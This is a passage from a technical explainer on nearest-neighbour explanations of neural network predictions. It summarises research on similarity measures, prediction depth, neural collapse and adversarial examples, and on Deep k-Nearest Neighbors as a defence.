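Because label agreement relies on recorded labels, it gives only a range for how often the network itself gives a query and its neighbour the same label. Suppose that label agreement is $a$ and that the network misclassifies a share $\epsilon$ of the retrieved neighbours. The share of pairs to which the network gives the same label, $s$, must then satisfy

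$$a - \epsilon \le s \le a + \epsilon.$$

With $a = 0.881$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$, it lies between 0.851 and 0.911.

### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, proposed three minimum requirements for a measure that retrieves similar training examples:

- The model randomization test ranks all the training examples by similarity to a query, first with the trained network and then with a copy whose parameters are random. If the ranking depends on what the network has learned, the correlation between the two should be close to 0.
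- The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to carry the label that the network predicts for the query. The success rate is therefore the label agreement.
- The identical subclass test divides the original classes at random into two groups and trains a network to tell only the groups apart. For a correctly classified query, the top-ranked example must come from the same original class. If cats and frogs are both in group A, a frog is not an acceptable match for a cat.

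The researchers ran these tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of numerical tables. They used seven neural networks and six logistic regression models, which are linear classifiers without hidden layers. They repeated each test ten times with 500 queries.

Besides Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and dot products, they tested five measures based on gradients. Two were influence functions and the adjusted version from *RelatIF*. The third, the Fisher kernel, resembles an influence function but replaces the Hessian with a different matrix. The last two were the dot product and cosine similarity of the gradients. The figures below are average success rates.

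| Measure | Vectors compared | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Euclidean distance | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Cosine similarity | Inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine similarity | Last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
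| Cosine similarity | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product | Inputs | Failed | 0.336 | 0.346 |
| Dot product | Last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Dot product | All hidden layers | Failed | 0.630 | 0.488 |
| Influence function | Gradients | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Adjusted influence function | Gradients | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Fisher kernel | Gradients | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |
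| Gradient dot product | Gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | Gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Gradient cosine scores highest, at 0.996, and is the measure Hanawa and colleagues recommend, but its score is that high partly because it uses the labels to rank the examples.

The averages for inputs and gradients include the logistic regression models, while those for hidden layers cover only the seven networks, so the rows are not quite comparable. On those seven networks, Euclidean distance between inputs averages about 0.59 on the class test and 0.61 on the subclass test. The last hidden layer is therefore slightly better than the input at finding the right subclass, although it scores slightly worse in the table. Gradient cosine drops to about 0.72 on the subclass test, just below cosine similarity over all hidden layers.

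Results also vary widely between networks. With MobileNetV2, which classified 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the nearest example by Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer had the predicted label for every query. With a much smaller network that had 72% accuracy, the nearest example had the predicted label for 75% of queries.

Someone who looks at ten neighbours will notice if any of them has a different label, so Hanawa and colleagues also counted how often all ten matched the prediction:

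| Network and data | Nearest example matches | All ten nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 98% |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Text network, news topics | 84% | 48% |
| Small network, vehicle types | 72% | 19% |

The randomization test allows fairly high correlations. Euclidean distance at the last hidden layer passed even though its correlation reached 0.62 on one tabular dataset. The measures that use all the hidden layers failed because their correlations were close to 0.8 on some datasets. One plausible reason for these high correlations is that early layers preserve much of the similarity between inputs even when their parameters are random.

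An explanation can score high on the class test without being faithful to the network. Euclidean distance between raw MNIST images matched the network's label 93% of the time, even though that distance does not depend on the network. A mismatch can also be informative, because if a network's representation of a cat photograph really is closest to that of a dog, showing the dog reveals something true about the network. Hanawa and colleagues therefore treat the class and subclass tests as tests of plausibility, arguing that users who see a dog as the reason for "cat" will stop trusting the model.

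### Dot products and long vectors

The dot product at the last hidden layer matched the predicted label only 58% of the time on average, compared with 89% for cosine similarity on the same vectors. The difference comes from the lengths of the vectors. Let $q$ be the query's vector, $a$ that of a suitable example and $b$ that of an unsuitable one. The dot product of $q$ and $a$ can be at most $\|q\|\,\|a\|$, so $b$ is certain to rank above $a$ whenever

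$$\|a\| < \|b\| \cos(q, b).$$

Suppose that $a$ has length 5 and points in the same direction as the query $q$, while $b$ has length 40 and a cosine similarity to $q$ of 0.15. Their scores are $5\|q\|$ and $6\|q\|$, so the search returns $b$. In fact, $b$ outscores every example of length 5 whenever its cosine similarity to the query exceeds 0.125. One long vector can therefore be the top result for queries from many different classes.

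Hanawa and colleagues saw this happen with the gradient measures that are also dot products: influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product. These measures selected only the few training images with very long vectors, largely regardless of class. In a network that sorted news stories by topic, replacing the dot product with cosine similarity raised the influence function's success on the class test from 24% to nearly 100%. However, the earlier results on class outliers suggest that this change may also remove informative examples.

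### Where a prediction settles

An average for each layer doesn't show which queries have neighbours that disagree with the prediction. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) compared individual queries using a measure called prediction depth. They found the most common label among each query's 30 nearest training examples at the input, after selected layers and at the softmax output. The prediction depth is the earliest of these points where that label matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it at every later point.

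Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat", and the votes from the input onwards are dog, cat, bird, cat, cat, cat. If the input counts as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3, because every vote from layer 3 onwards matches the network's label. The vote at layer 1 also matches, but the vote at layer 2 does not.

Baldock and colleagues measured prediction depth in three kinds of network on four image datasets. Predictions for typical, clear images settled in early layers, while those for confusing or mislabelled training images often settled only near the output. Predictions that settled early were more likely to be correct and to stay the same when the researchers trained new networks on different subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the margin, so predictions that settle late tend to be borderline ones, whose safe radius is usually small.

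This makes neighbours harder to use as explanations. People are more likely to want an explanation for a strange or borderline case than for an obvious one, but the neighbours of a strange or borderline case often have a different label from the predicted one in all but the last few layers.

The pattern is more complicated for images outside the training set, and the bird photographs in CIFAR-10 illustrate it:

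- Small garden birds were easy to classify and settled early.
- Birds flying against a blue sky also settled early, but usually as "airplane". The neighbours and the network agreed with each other, and both were wrong.
- Ostriches settled late when the network had not trained on them, but early when it had.
- Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird settled late in both cases.

For images like the ostriches, neighbours in the middle of the network were often a better guide to the true label than the network's own prediction. Baldock and colleagues picked the 100 most extreme examples. The network classified 25% of them correctly, while the neighbours' vote at layer 4 was right for 98%. The selection accounts for some of this gap, because the researchers chose images that had settled early on their recorded label when they were part of the training data. Still, the result shows that neighbours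 can indicate the correct label while leading a user to expect a different prediction from the one the network made.

Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool that displays these votes layer by layer. In a network that classified 89.93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, they found a group of images whose neighbours' labels tended to differ from the prediction at every layer. Many were cats whose neighbours in the inner layers were also labelled "cat".

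How early neighbours start to share a label also depends on the network and the task. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) defines neighbourhood overlap, which can be the average share of a point's neighbours that belong to its class. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that this share stays near zero in ResNet152 up to layer 142 and then rises abruptly. A search nine-tenths of the way through that network would therefore return almost no neighbours from the query's class.

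The same measure can compare two layers by the share of neighbours they have in common. Comparing a hidden layer with the output this way comes closer to testing the output claim than label agreement does, since it compares outputs directly and needs no recorded labels. But it still compares rankings, so it doesn't show how similar the outputs are.

### Neural collapse

Late layers have the highest label agreement partly because they discard differences between members of the same class. The extreme form of this is neural collapse, which can appear when training continues after a network classifies every training example correctly. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), the last hidden layer's activations for each class's training examples converge on their average, and the network comes to predict the class whose average is nearest to a new input's activation.

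The review measures the convergence as

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how far examples vary around their own class average, $\Sigma_B$ describes how far the class averages vary around the overall average, and $\dagger$ denotes a generalized inverse. With two classes and one activation, a variance of 0.01 within classes and 4 between them gives $0.5 \times 0.01/4 = 0.00125$. Complete collapse gives 0.

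Complete collapse would make label agreement perfect. Let $\mu_c$ be the average for class $c$. Every training example $x_i$ in that class then has the representation $\mu_c$, so its distance to the query is

$$\|h_l(x) - h_l(x_i)\| = \|h_l(x) - \mu_c\|.$$

The nearest training example must therefore belong to the class with the nearest average, which is also the class the network predicts. But all the examples in that class are equally close. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

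Real networks collapse only partially, so the search can still rank training examples by distance, but the ranking may depend on small differences. If a query lies 2 units from the average for "cat" and every training cat lies within 0.01 of that average, every cat is between 1.99 and 2.01 units from the query. The nearest cat may be less than 1% closer than the farthest.

Collapse also makes a query's output less similar to its neighbours' outputs than their labels suggest. Training examples with nearly the same representation have nearly the same output, which is usually very confident. Suppose the network gives the training cats a 0.99 probability of "cat" but gives a borderline query only 0.55. All ten neighbours could be cats that the network classifies correctly, and a display of their matching labels would hide the network's uncertainty about the query.

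*Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) reports some collapse in most hidden layers, and generally more in deeper ones. Variation within classes fell mostly in the shallower layers, while the angles between class averages kept growing with depth. Simple datasets needed only the shallower layers, but difficult ones needed the whole network, which is consistent with the early agreement on MNIST and the late agreement on CIFAR-10. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) reports a common structure across image and language tasks.

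The subclass test shows what this can cost. These are the results of Hanawa and colleagues for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10:

| Similarity measure | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, inputs | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Euclidean distance, all hidden layers | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | 0.97 | 0.71 |

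If each group contains five of the original classes, a random example from the right group would match the subclass 20% of the time. Nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer match it only slightly more often, 29% of the time. The nearest neighbour of a cat labelled "group A" may thus be a frog or a ship from group A almost as often as another cat. Earlier layers keep more of the distinction between subclasses, since including them raises the score to 49% for Euclidean distance and 71% for cosine similarity.

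The two columns use different networks. The one in the subclass test was trained to distinguish only two groups, not to separate cats from frogs. This makes the test harsher than ordinary use, although real classes often have unlabelled subtypes too. MobileNetV2 is also an extreme case. Across all seven networks, the average for Euclidean distance rises only from 0.631 at the last hidden layer to 0.691 over all layers, and MobileNetV2 alone accounts for about half of the increase. In the networks for question types and vehicle types, using all layers instead of the last hidden layer made almost no difference.

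The best layer therefore depends on the purpose. The last hidden layer is a reasonable choice for finding examples that share the predicted label. An earlier layer may work better for finding the cats that most resemble a given cat, but more of the neighbours will have a different label.

### Text classifiers

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied Papernot and McDaniel's method to text, using an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word, and a convolutional network. They replaced each network's softmax output with a vote among the 75 nearest training examples at every layer they used. Unlike the studies above, they labelled the training examples with the network's own predictions, so the votes reflect how the network classifies the neighbours.

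| Task | LSTM | LSTM, neighbours | Convolutional | Convolutional, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 86.7% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Customer reviews | 82.7% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Question type | 91.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| Opinion polarity | 88.9% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 88.7% |
| Subjective or objective | 94.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |

The vote and the network have almost identical accuracies, but this doesn't show that they agree on individual sentences. On film reviews, the LSTM is wrong 13.3% of the time and the vote 13.4%. If they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 26.7% of reviews, though they probably share most of their mistakes.

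Wallace and colleagues also found that the share of neighbours with the predicted label behaves differently from the network's confidence. They removed each word of a film review in turn and measured how much each number fell. By their threshold, an average of 5.79 words per review mattered to the network's confidence, but only 3.65 mattered to the share of matching neighbours. Removing a word can change the network's confidence while barely changing the neighbours' labels, so the share is a poor substitute for confidence.

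Rajani and colleagues used the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa, which worked best for them, as it did for the image networks. They kept each model's prediction when it was confident and otherwise used a weighted vote among its neighbours. On a difficult set of sentence pairs, this raised BERT's accuracy from 47.2% to 48.5% and RoBERTa's from 44.4% to 47.9%. The gains must come from pairs on which the neighbours and the model disagreed, so here too some of the disagreement falls on the model's least certain predictions.

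Rajani and colleagues also used mismatches to find labelling errors. They deliberately mislabelled 10% of a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs, then flagged every nearest neighbour whose label differed from BERT's prediction for the query. Of the flagged examples, 84% were ones they had mislabelled, and the method found 73% of all the examples they had mislabelled. In a dataset with many labelling errors, a mismatch may therefore reflect an annotator's mistake rather than a difference in how the model treats the two texts.

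### Recent transformers

Newer work gives reason to doubt that the last layer is always best, although much of it uses linear probes instead of neighbours. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to test what information it can recover from them. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes to predict a language model's later behaviour. Early layers worked poorly, but whether middle or late layers worked best depended on the dataset. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) probed every layer of several 18-layer language models for information relevant to a retrieval task, and found that accuracy typically peaked at intermediate layers and then declined.

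Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, suggest why early layers are weak. When they converted intermediate activations into next-word predictions, the top predictions in early layers were mostly common words, and later layers replaced them with words that suited the context. Two texts may therefore be close at an early layer, before the model has computed what distinguishes their continuations. But probes are only indirect evidence about neighbours, because a probe can learn to rely on a few useful directions and ignore the rest, whereas Euclidean distance counts every direction equally.

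Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, did test neighbours. These transformers receive a table of labelled rows along with some unlabelled rows, and predict the missing labels without any further training. The stored examples are thus the labelled rows, which are part of the model's input. The researchers compared three models on 49 datasets with simple rules that used the models' internal activations:

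| Model | Model's accuracy | Five nearest neighbours | Attention-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.547 | 0.804 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.856 | 0.470 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.789 | 0.815 |

In TabICLv2, neighbours at the final layer matched the model's prediction on most queries. In TabPFNv2, they matched on only about half, well below the rate for neighbours found from the raw inputs. The reverse is true in image classifiers, where neighbours match most often at the last layer and least often at the input. The three models are about equally accurate, so their accuracy can't be used to tell which of them has useful neighbours.

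TabPFNv2's predictions seem to depend on similar rows, but not on those closest in the final layer. At layer 9, its attention concentrates on a handful of labelled rows, and the largest weight averages 0.925. A vote among the labelled rows, weighted by this attention, came within five percentage points of the model's accuracy, and its probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.89. When Biloš and colleagues made the model attend to all rows equally at that layer, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common label. Distances at layer 8 accounted for only about half of the variation in the attention weights. So for this model, the rows with the most attention at layer 9 would probably explain a prediction better than the nearest neighbours at any one layer.

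## Distance at the input layer and adversarial examples

A neighbour search can also compare the inputs themselves, treating them as layer 0. The completeness premise then holds, since the input contains everything the network receives. But the stability premise has to hold for the entire network, and the distance reflects nothing the network has learned.

### The same neighbours for every network

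The Euclidean distance between two photographs depends only on their pixel values, so a trained network, an untrained copy with random weights and a network trained for a different task would all get the same neighbours. If one network labels a query "cat" and another labels it "dog", the search returns the same ten photographs as the explanation for both predictions, so the photographs can't account for the disagreement. This is why distance between inputs failed the model randomization test.

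Raw-input neighbours are still a useful baseline for a search at a hidden layer. If that search returns almost the same examples as a search on raw pixels, the examples provide little evidence of what the network has learned, however convincing they look.

Pixel distance also separates images that most networks would treat alike. For example, the four-pixel row (1, 0, 1, 0) is a striped pattern. Shifting the stripes by one pixel gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which is at a distance of 2 from the original. A uniform grey row, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is at a distance of only 1. A nearest-neighbour search would therefore rank the grey row above the shifted stripes.

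The opposite failure matters more for the output claim: two inputs can be almost identical and still receive different predictions.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly so that the model's prediction changes. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term, treated the search for one as an optimization problem. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network predict $t$:

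$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y}(x + r) = t,$$

with every pixel value of $x + r$ between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard. They approximated it by minimizing a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the label $t$, and adjusting the weight.

They found such a change for every image they tried, in both digit and photograph classifiers. They made AlexNet label a varied set of photographs "ostrich", although the altered versions looked the same as the originals. The typical change per pixel value was 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Two images can therefore be very close at layer 0 and still get different predicted labels.

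The direction of a change to an image matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues trained three small networks on MNIST digits, with error rates of 2.0% to 2.1% on unaltered test images. Adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel raised the error to 100%, while random noise of the same size raised it only to between 2.2% and 2.6%. With noise about 16 times as strong, which left the digits hardly readable, the networks were still correct about half the time.

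These directions are partly shared between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. They made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The second network misclassified 43% of these enlarged examples, compared with 2.7% of images with equally strong random noise.

### How many small changes add up

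Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple mechanism. Suppose a network computes a linear score $w \cdot x$. Adding a change $\eta$ to the input changes the score by

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) - w \cdot x = w \cdot \eta.$$

If no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the score rises most when every value with a positive weight goes up by $\epsilon$ and every value with a negative weight goes down by $\epsilon$. With $n$ values and weights of average size $m$, this increase is $\epsilon m n$.

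A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these values, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each value changes by 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change then moves the score by only about 0.00031. If all the changes match the signs of the weights, their effects add up to $3{,}072 \times 0.00031 \approx 0.96$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.00031 \approx 0.017$.

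| Signs of the changes | Change to each value | Euclidean distance from the original | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the weights | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.96 |
| Random | 0.031 | 1.74 | about 0.017 |

The two altered images are equally far from the original, but one changes the score about 55 times as much as the other. Suppose the score is the cat logit minus the dog logit, and it starts at 0.5. Random changes would almost always leave it between 0.45 and 0.55. Changes that oppose the signs of the weights would reduce it to −0.46, which would change the label to "dog".

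The Lipschitz constant of this score is the length of the weight vector, $0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.55$. Multiplying it by the distance of 1.74 gives 0.96 again, so the matched change has the largest effect possible for a change of that length. The safe radius for a gap of 0.5 is about 0.90. Both images lie outside it, but only one gets a different label.

The effect grows with the number of input values, $n$, so individually invisible changes can alter the score more in an image with more pixels. If the weights stay the same size, the largest change in the score is proportional to $n$. Larger inputs usually come with smaller weights, but even if the weight vector keeps the same length, the largest change grows with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of changes with random signs stays constant.

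A deep network is not linear, but its gradient gives a linear approximation around any input. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to create adversarial examples in a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x)\big),$$

where $\nabla_x L(x)$ records how the loss responds to each input value. With changes of 0.1 per value on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the results, and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. On MNIST, with changes of 0.25, a classifier without hidden layers got 99.9% wrong. The failure of such a simple model supports the view that adversarial examples don't require a complicated, highly nonlinear function.

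The linear account is incomplete for deep networks because it assumes that the network is close to linear between the original image and the altered one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the line between the two images crosses many regions, within each of which the network computes a single linear function. Steps in the fast gradient sign direction tended to cross more regions than steps in random directions. The linear calculation still shows how thousands of negligible changes can together produce a large effect, but the slopes it treats as constant change along the way.

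In a hidden layer with thousands of activations, $g_l$ can also add up small differences. Szegedy and colleagues created adversarial changes to the outputs of each layer and used them in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes of a fixed size in their hidden activations. The networks whose activations had no upper limit ended up with very large activations, which made the changes small by comparison. This is another reason to consider the scale of the activations before calling a hidden-layer distance small.

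### How far apart real images lie

Stored collections of real photographs do not normally contain adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that these inputs are so improbable that they rarely or never appear in a test set. A neighbour search might therefore be safe in practice if real images with different labels are never close together.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close they come. They used the maximum distance, which is the largest difference in any single input value:

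$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \max_p |x_p - x'_p|.$$

For each test image, they found the closest training image from a different class. The table compares the smallest of these distances in each dataset with the largest change that adversarial attacks on that dataset typically make to any pixel value.

| Dataset | Typical attack size | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
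| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet, nine broad classes | 0.005 | 0.224 |

The objection that adversarial pairs are artificial is correct for these datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest real pair from different classes is seven times as far apart as an image and its adversarial version, so searching the training images will not return a nearly identical photograph from a different class.

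A few training images were exceptions. Restricted ImageNet contained three images that each appeared twice, once labelled "cat" and once labelled "dog", and SVHN contained one house number labelled both 1 and 5. These pairs are the reverse of adversarial examples, because their labels differ but the network must give both copies the same output, since the inputs are identical.

Separation between classes doesn't justify inferring that neighbouring images get similar predictions, because real images are also far from their neighbours in the same class. In CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that the average distance from a test image to the closest training image of another class was 0.479. When they gave all the images random labels and repeated the measurement, the average was 0.475. With ten classes, random labels exclude only about a tenth of the training images from each search, so the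 second figure is roughly the distance to the nearest image of any class. A typical test image's nearest neighbour is thus about as far away as the nearest image from another class. Classes are easier to tell apart on MNIST, where the corresponding averages were 0.990 and 0.904.

A small change to an image can alter a network's prediction well within the distance to the nearest real image. Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified 93.81% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Attacks that changed no value by more than 0.031 reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, while the nearest real image is typically about fifteen times that distance away. A guarantee of stability based on distance alone therefore cannot extend as far as a real neighbour.

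The network may still give both images the same label, because the difference between two real photographs is not designed to exploit its weights. But something other than a short distance must then explain why the labels match.

The data doesn't make this instability inevitable. Yang and colleagues prove that if the classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly and keeps that label after any change smaller than $r$. The classifier chooses the class $c$ with the smallest $d_c(x)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of class $c$. For an image of a cat, $d_{\text{cat}} = 0$ and $d_{\text{dog}} \ge 2r$. After a change smaller than $r$, $d_{\text{cat}}$ is still below $r$ and $d_{\text{dog}}$ is above it, so the label remains "cat". The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart, so $r$ would be 0.106, more than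 three times the usual attack size.

Raw-input neighbours would explain this classifier faithfully, since it bases its decisions on distances between inputs. Ordinary networks behave differently because of how they learn. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images as well, it reached 100% accuracy on them and kept 99.99% under attack. This shows that the architecture can represent a robust solution, although such a network is useless for prediction. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses how much training data they need.

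### One word in a film review

Text doesn't have the separation that Yang and colleagues found in images. Consider a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with the following query and two stored reviews:

- Query: "I would recommend this film to anyone who enjoys slow dramas"
- Review E: "I would not recommend this film to anyone who enjoys slow dramas"
- Review F: "A quiet, patient family story that I loved"

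A simple way to turn a text into a vector is to count how often each word occurs. The query has 11 words, all of which occur in E along with "not", so the cosine similarity between the query and E is $11/\sqrt{11 \times 12} \approx 0.96$. F shares only the word "I" with the query, for a similarity of $1/\sqrt{11 \times 8} \approx 0.11$. The search therefore returns E rather than F, even though a competent network labels E negative and both F and the query positive.

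Unlike an adversarial image, E is the kind of sentence that real reviewers often write, and nobody had to design it to fool a network. Another difference is that the network is right to change its prediction. A sentiment classifier that gave the query and E the same label would be more stable but less accurate.

Replacing each word with a fixed vector and averaging the vectors doesn't help. If the query's average is $a$ and the vector for "not" is $v$, the average for E is

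$$\frac{11a + v}{12} = a + \frac{v - a}{12}.$$

In a 200-word review, adding "not" would move the average by only 1/201 of the difference between $v$ and $a$. The decisive word affects the distance less when the text is longer.

Comparing the texts position by position has the opposite problem. Adding "really" after "I" moves every later word one place along, so a change that preserves the meaning counts as a change to almost the whole sentence. A useful distance would have to give "not" more weight than "really", and those weights depend on what the network has learned to do with each word.

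### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

If two inputs are close at layer 0 but receive very different outputs, the network must move them apart somewhere in between. Comparing neighbours at every layer might therefore reveal where an adversarial example goes wrong. Papernot and McDaniel designed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors partly for this purpose. The method leaves the trained network unchanged but replaces its final decision with one based on neighbours:

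1. At each layer, find the 75 training examples whose representations are closest to the query's by cosine similarity, and collect their recorded labels.
2. For each candidate label $j$, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label. This is the nonconformity of $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_l \big|\{i \in N_l(x) : y_i \ne j\}\big|,$$

where $N_l(x)$ is the set of neighbours at layer $l$ and $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$.

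3. Calculate the same quantity for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network has not trained on, using each example's true label.
4. For each candidate label, find the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high as the query's:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\big|\{\text{calibration examples with } \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}\big|}{\text{size of the calibration set}}.$$

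5. Predict the label with the largest $p_j$. That largest value is the credibility of the prediction, and 1 minus the second-largest value is its confidence.

Comparing the number of mismatched neighbours with the calibration set shows whether it is unusually high. Fifty might be normal on a difficult dataset, even for correct labels, but would be a warning on an easy one.

As an illustration, suppose someone alters a picture of a 7 so that a network with four layers labels it 2. The 300 neighbours might have these labels:

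| Layer | Labelled 7 | Labelled 2 | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 72 | 1 |
| Total | 134 | 140 | 26 |

The nonconformity is $300 - 134 = 166$ for the label 7 and $300 - 140 = 160$ for the label 2. If 21 of 750 calibration examples have a nonconformity of at least 166 and 24 have at least 160, then $p_7 = 0.028$ and $p_2 = 0.032$. If no other label has a higher p-value than these, the method predicts 2, with a credibility of 0.032 and a confidence of 0.972. The high confidence means only that the other labels have little support, and the user can tell from the low credibility that the label 2 has little support too.

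The vote is also close. If four of the neighbours labelled 2 had been labelled 7, the method would have recovered the correct label.

Showing neighbours from only one layer would hide the disagreement between layers. At layer 4, the last layer, nearly all the neighbours are labelled 2, which makes the network's mistaken prediction of 2 look well supported. At layer 1, most have the correct label, 7. The first-layer neighbours are better evidence of what the picture shows, though the last-layer ones better indicate the network's output.

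Papernot and McDaniel describe adversarial examples in general as shifting this way, from the original class in early layers to the wrong class in late ones. What they measured directly was the number of different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer, which was higher in the early layers for adversarial images than for ordinary ones. This indicates early ambiguity, but it doesn't track the original class from layer to layer. The description is also only right if early neighbours belong to the right class, and for harder images they often don't, as the low label agreement at the first convolution on CIFAR-10 showed.

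### Results against weak and strong attacks

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, on SVHN house numbers and on GTSRB traffic signs, which fall into 43 classes. On ordinary images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's on all three datasets. They then created adversarial examples with three attacks: the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step; the basic iterative method, which takes many smaller steps; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a change that is very small in Euclidean distance and just enough to alter the label.

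| Dataset | Attack | Network's accuracy | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | Basic iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Fast gradient sign | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | Basic iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Fast gradient sign | 12.3% | 22.3% |
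| Traffic signs | Basic iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

The method does better than the network in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 13.6% to 94.4%. It does best against the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose images barely cross the network's decision boundary and so tend to keep many neighbours from their original class. It misclassifies more than four in five of the images produced by the basic iterative method.

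The Carlini-Wagner results are also strong evidence that the neighbours do not always explain the network's prediction. On MNIST, the neighbours' majority vote across the network's layers was correct for 94.4% of the altered images, while the network was correct for 0.7%. Anyone who inferred the network's prediction from that vote would therefore have been wrong for at least 93.7% of the images. The neighbours explain the prediction of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a different classifier built from the same representations.

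Low credibility identified many of the remaining errors. On traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the network often gave its wrong label a probability above 0.9 under the first two attacks. However, a threshold of 0.5 could also flag up to half of ordinary images, even if they come from the same source as the calibration set. Under the same condition, a threshold of 0.05 should flag about 5% of them at most.

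These attacks targeted the network without accounting for the vote. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack on the method itself, which altered images to match another class's representation at the first layer. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3 per value, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1. They argue that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, or looked like the wrong digit. Later attacks designed for this kind of defence showed that it was less robust than the original results suggested.

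### Adversarial robustness in 2025 and 2026

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples in the training data. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a network's error on fast gradient sign images of MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size was almost useless, leaving the error at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise, because random changes rarely shift an image in a harmful direction.

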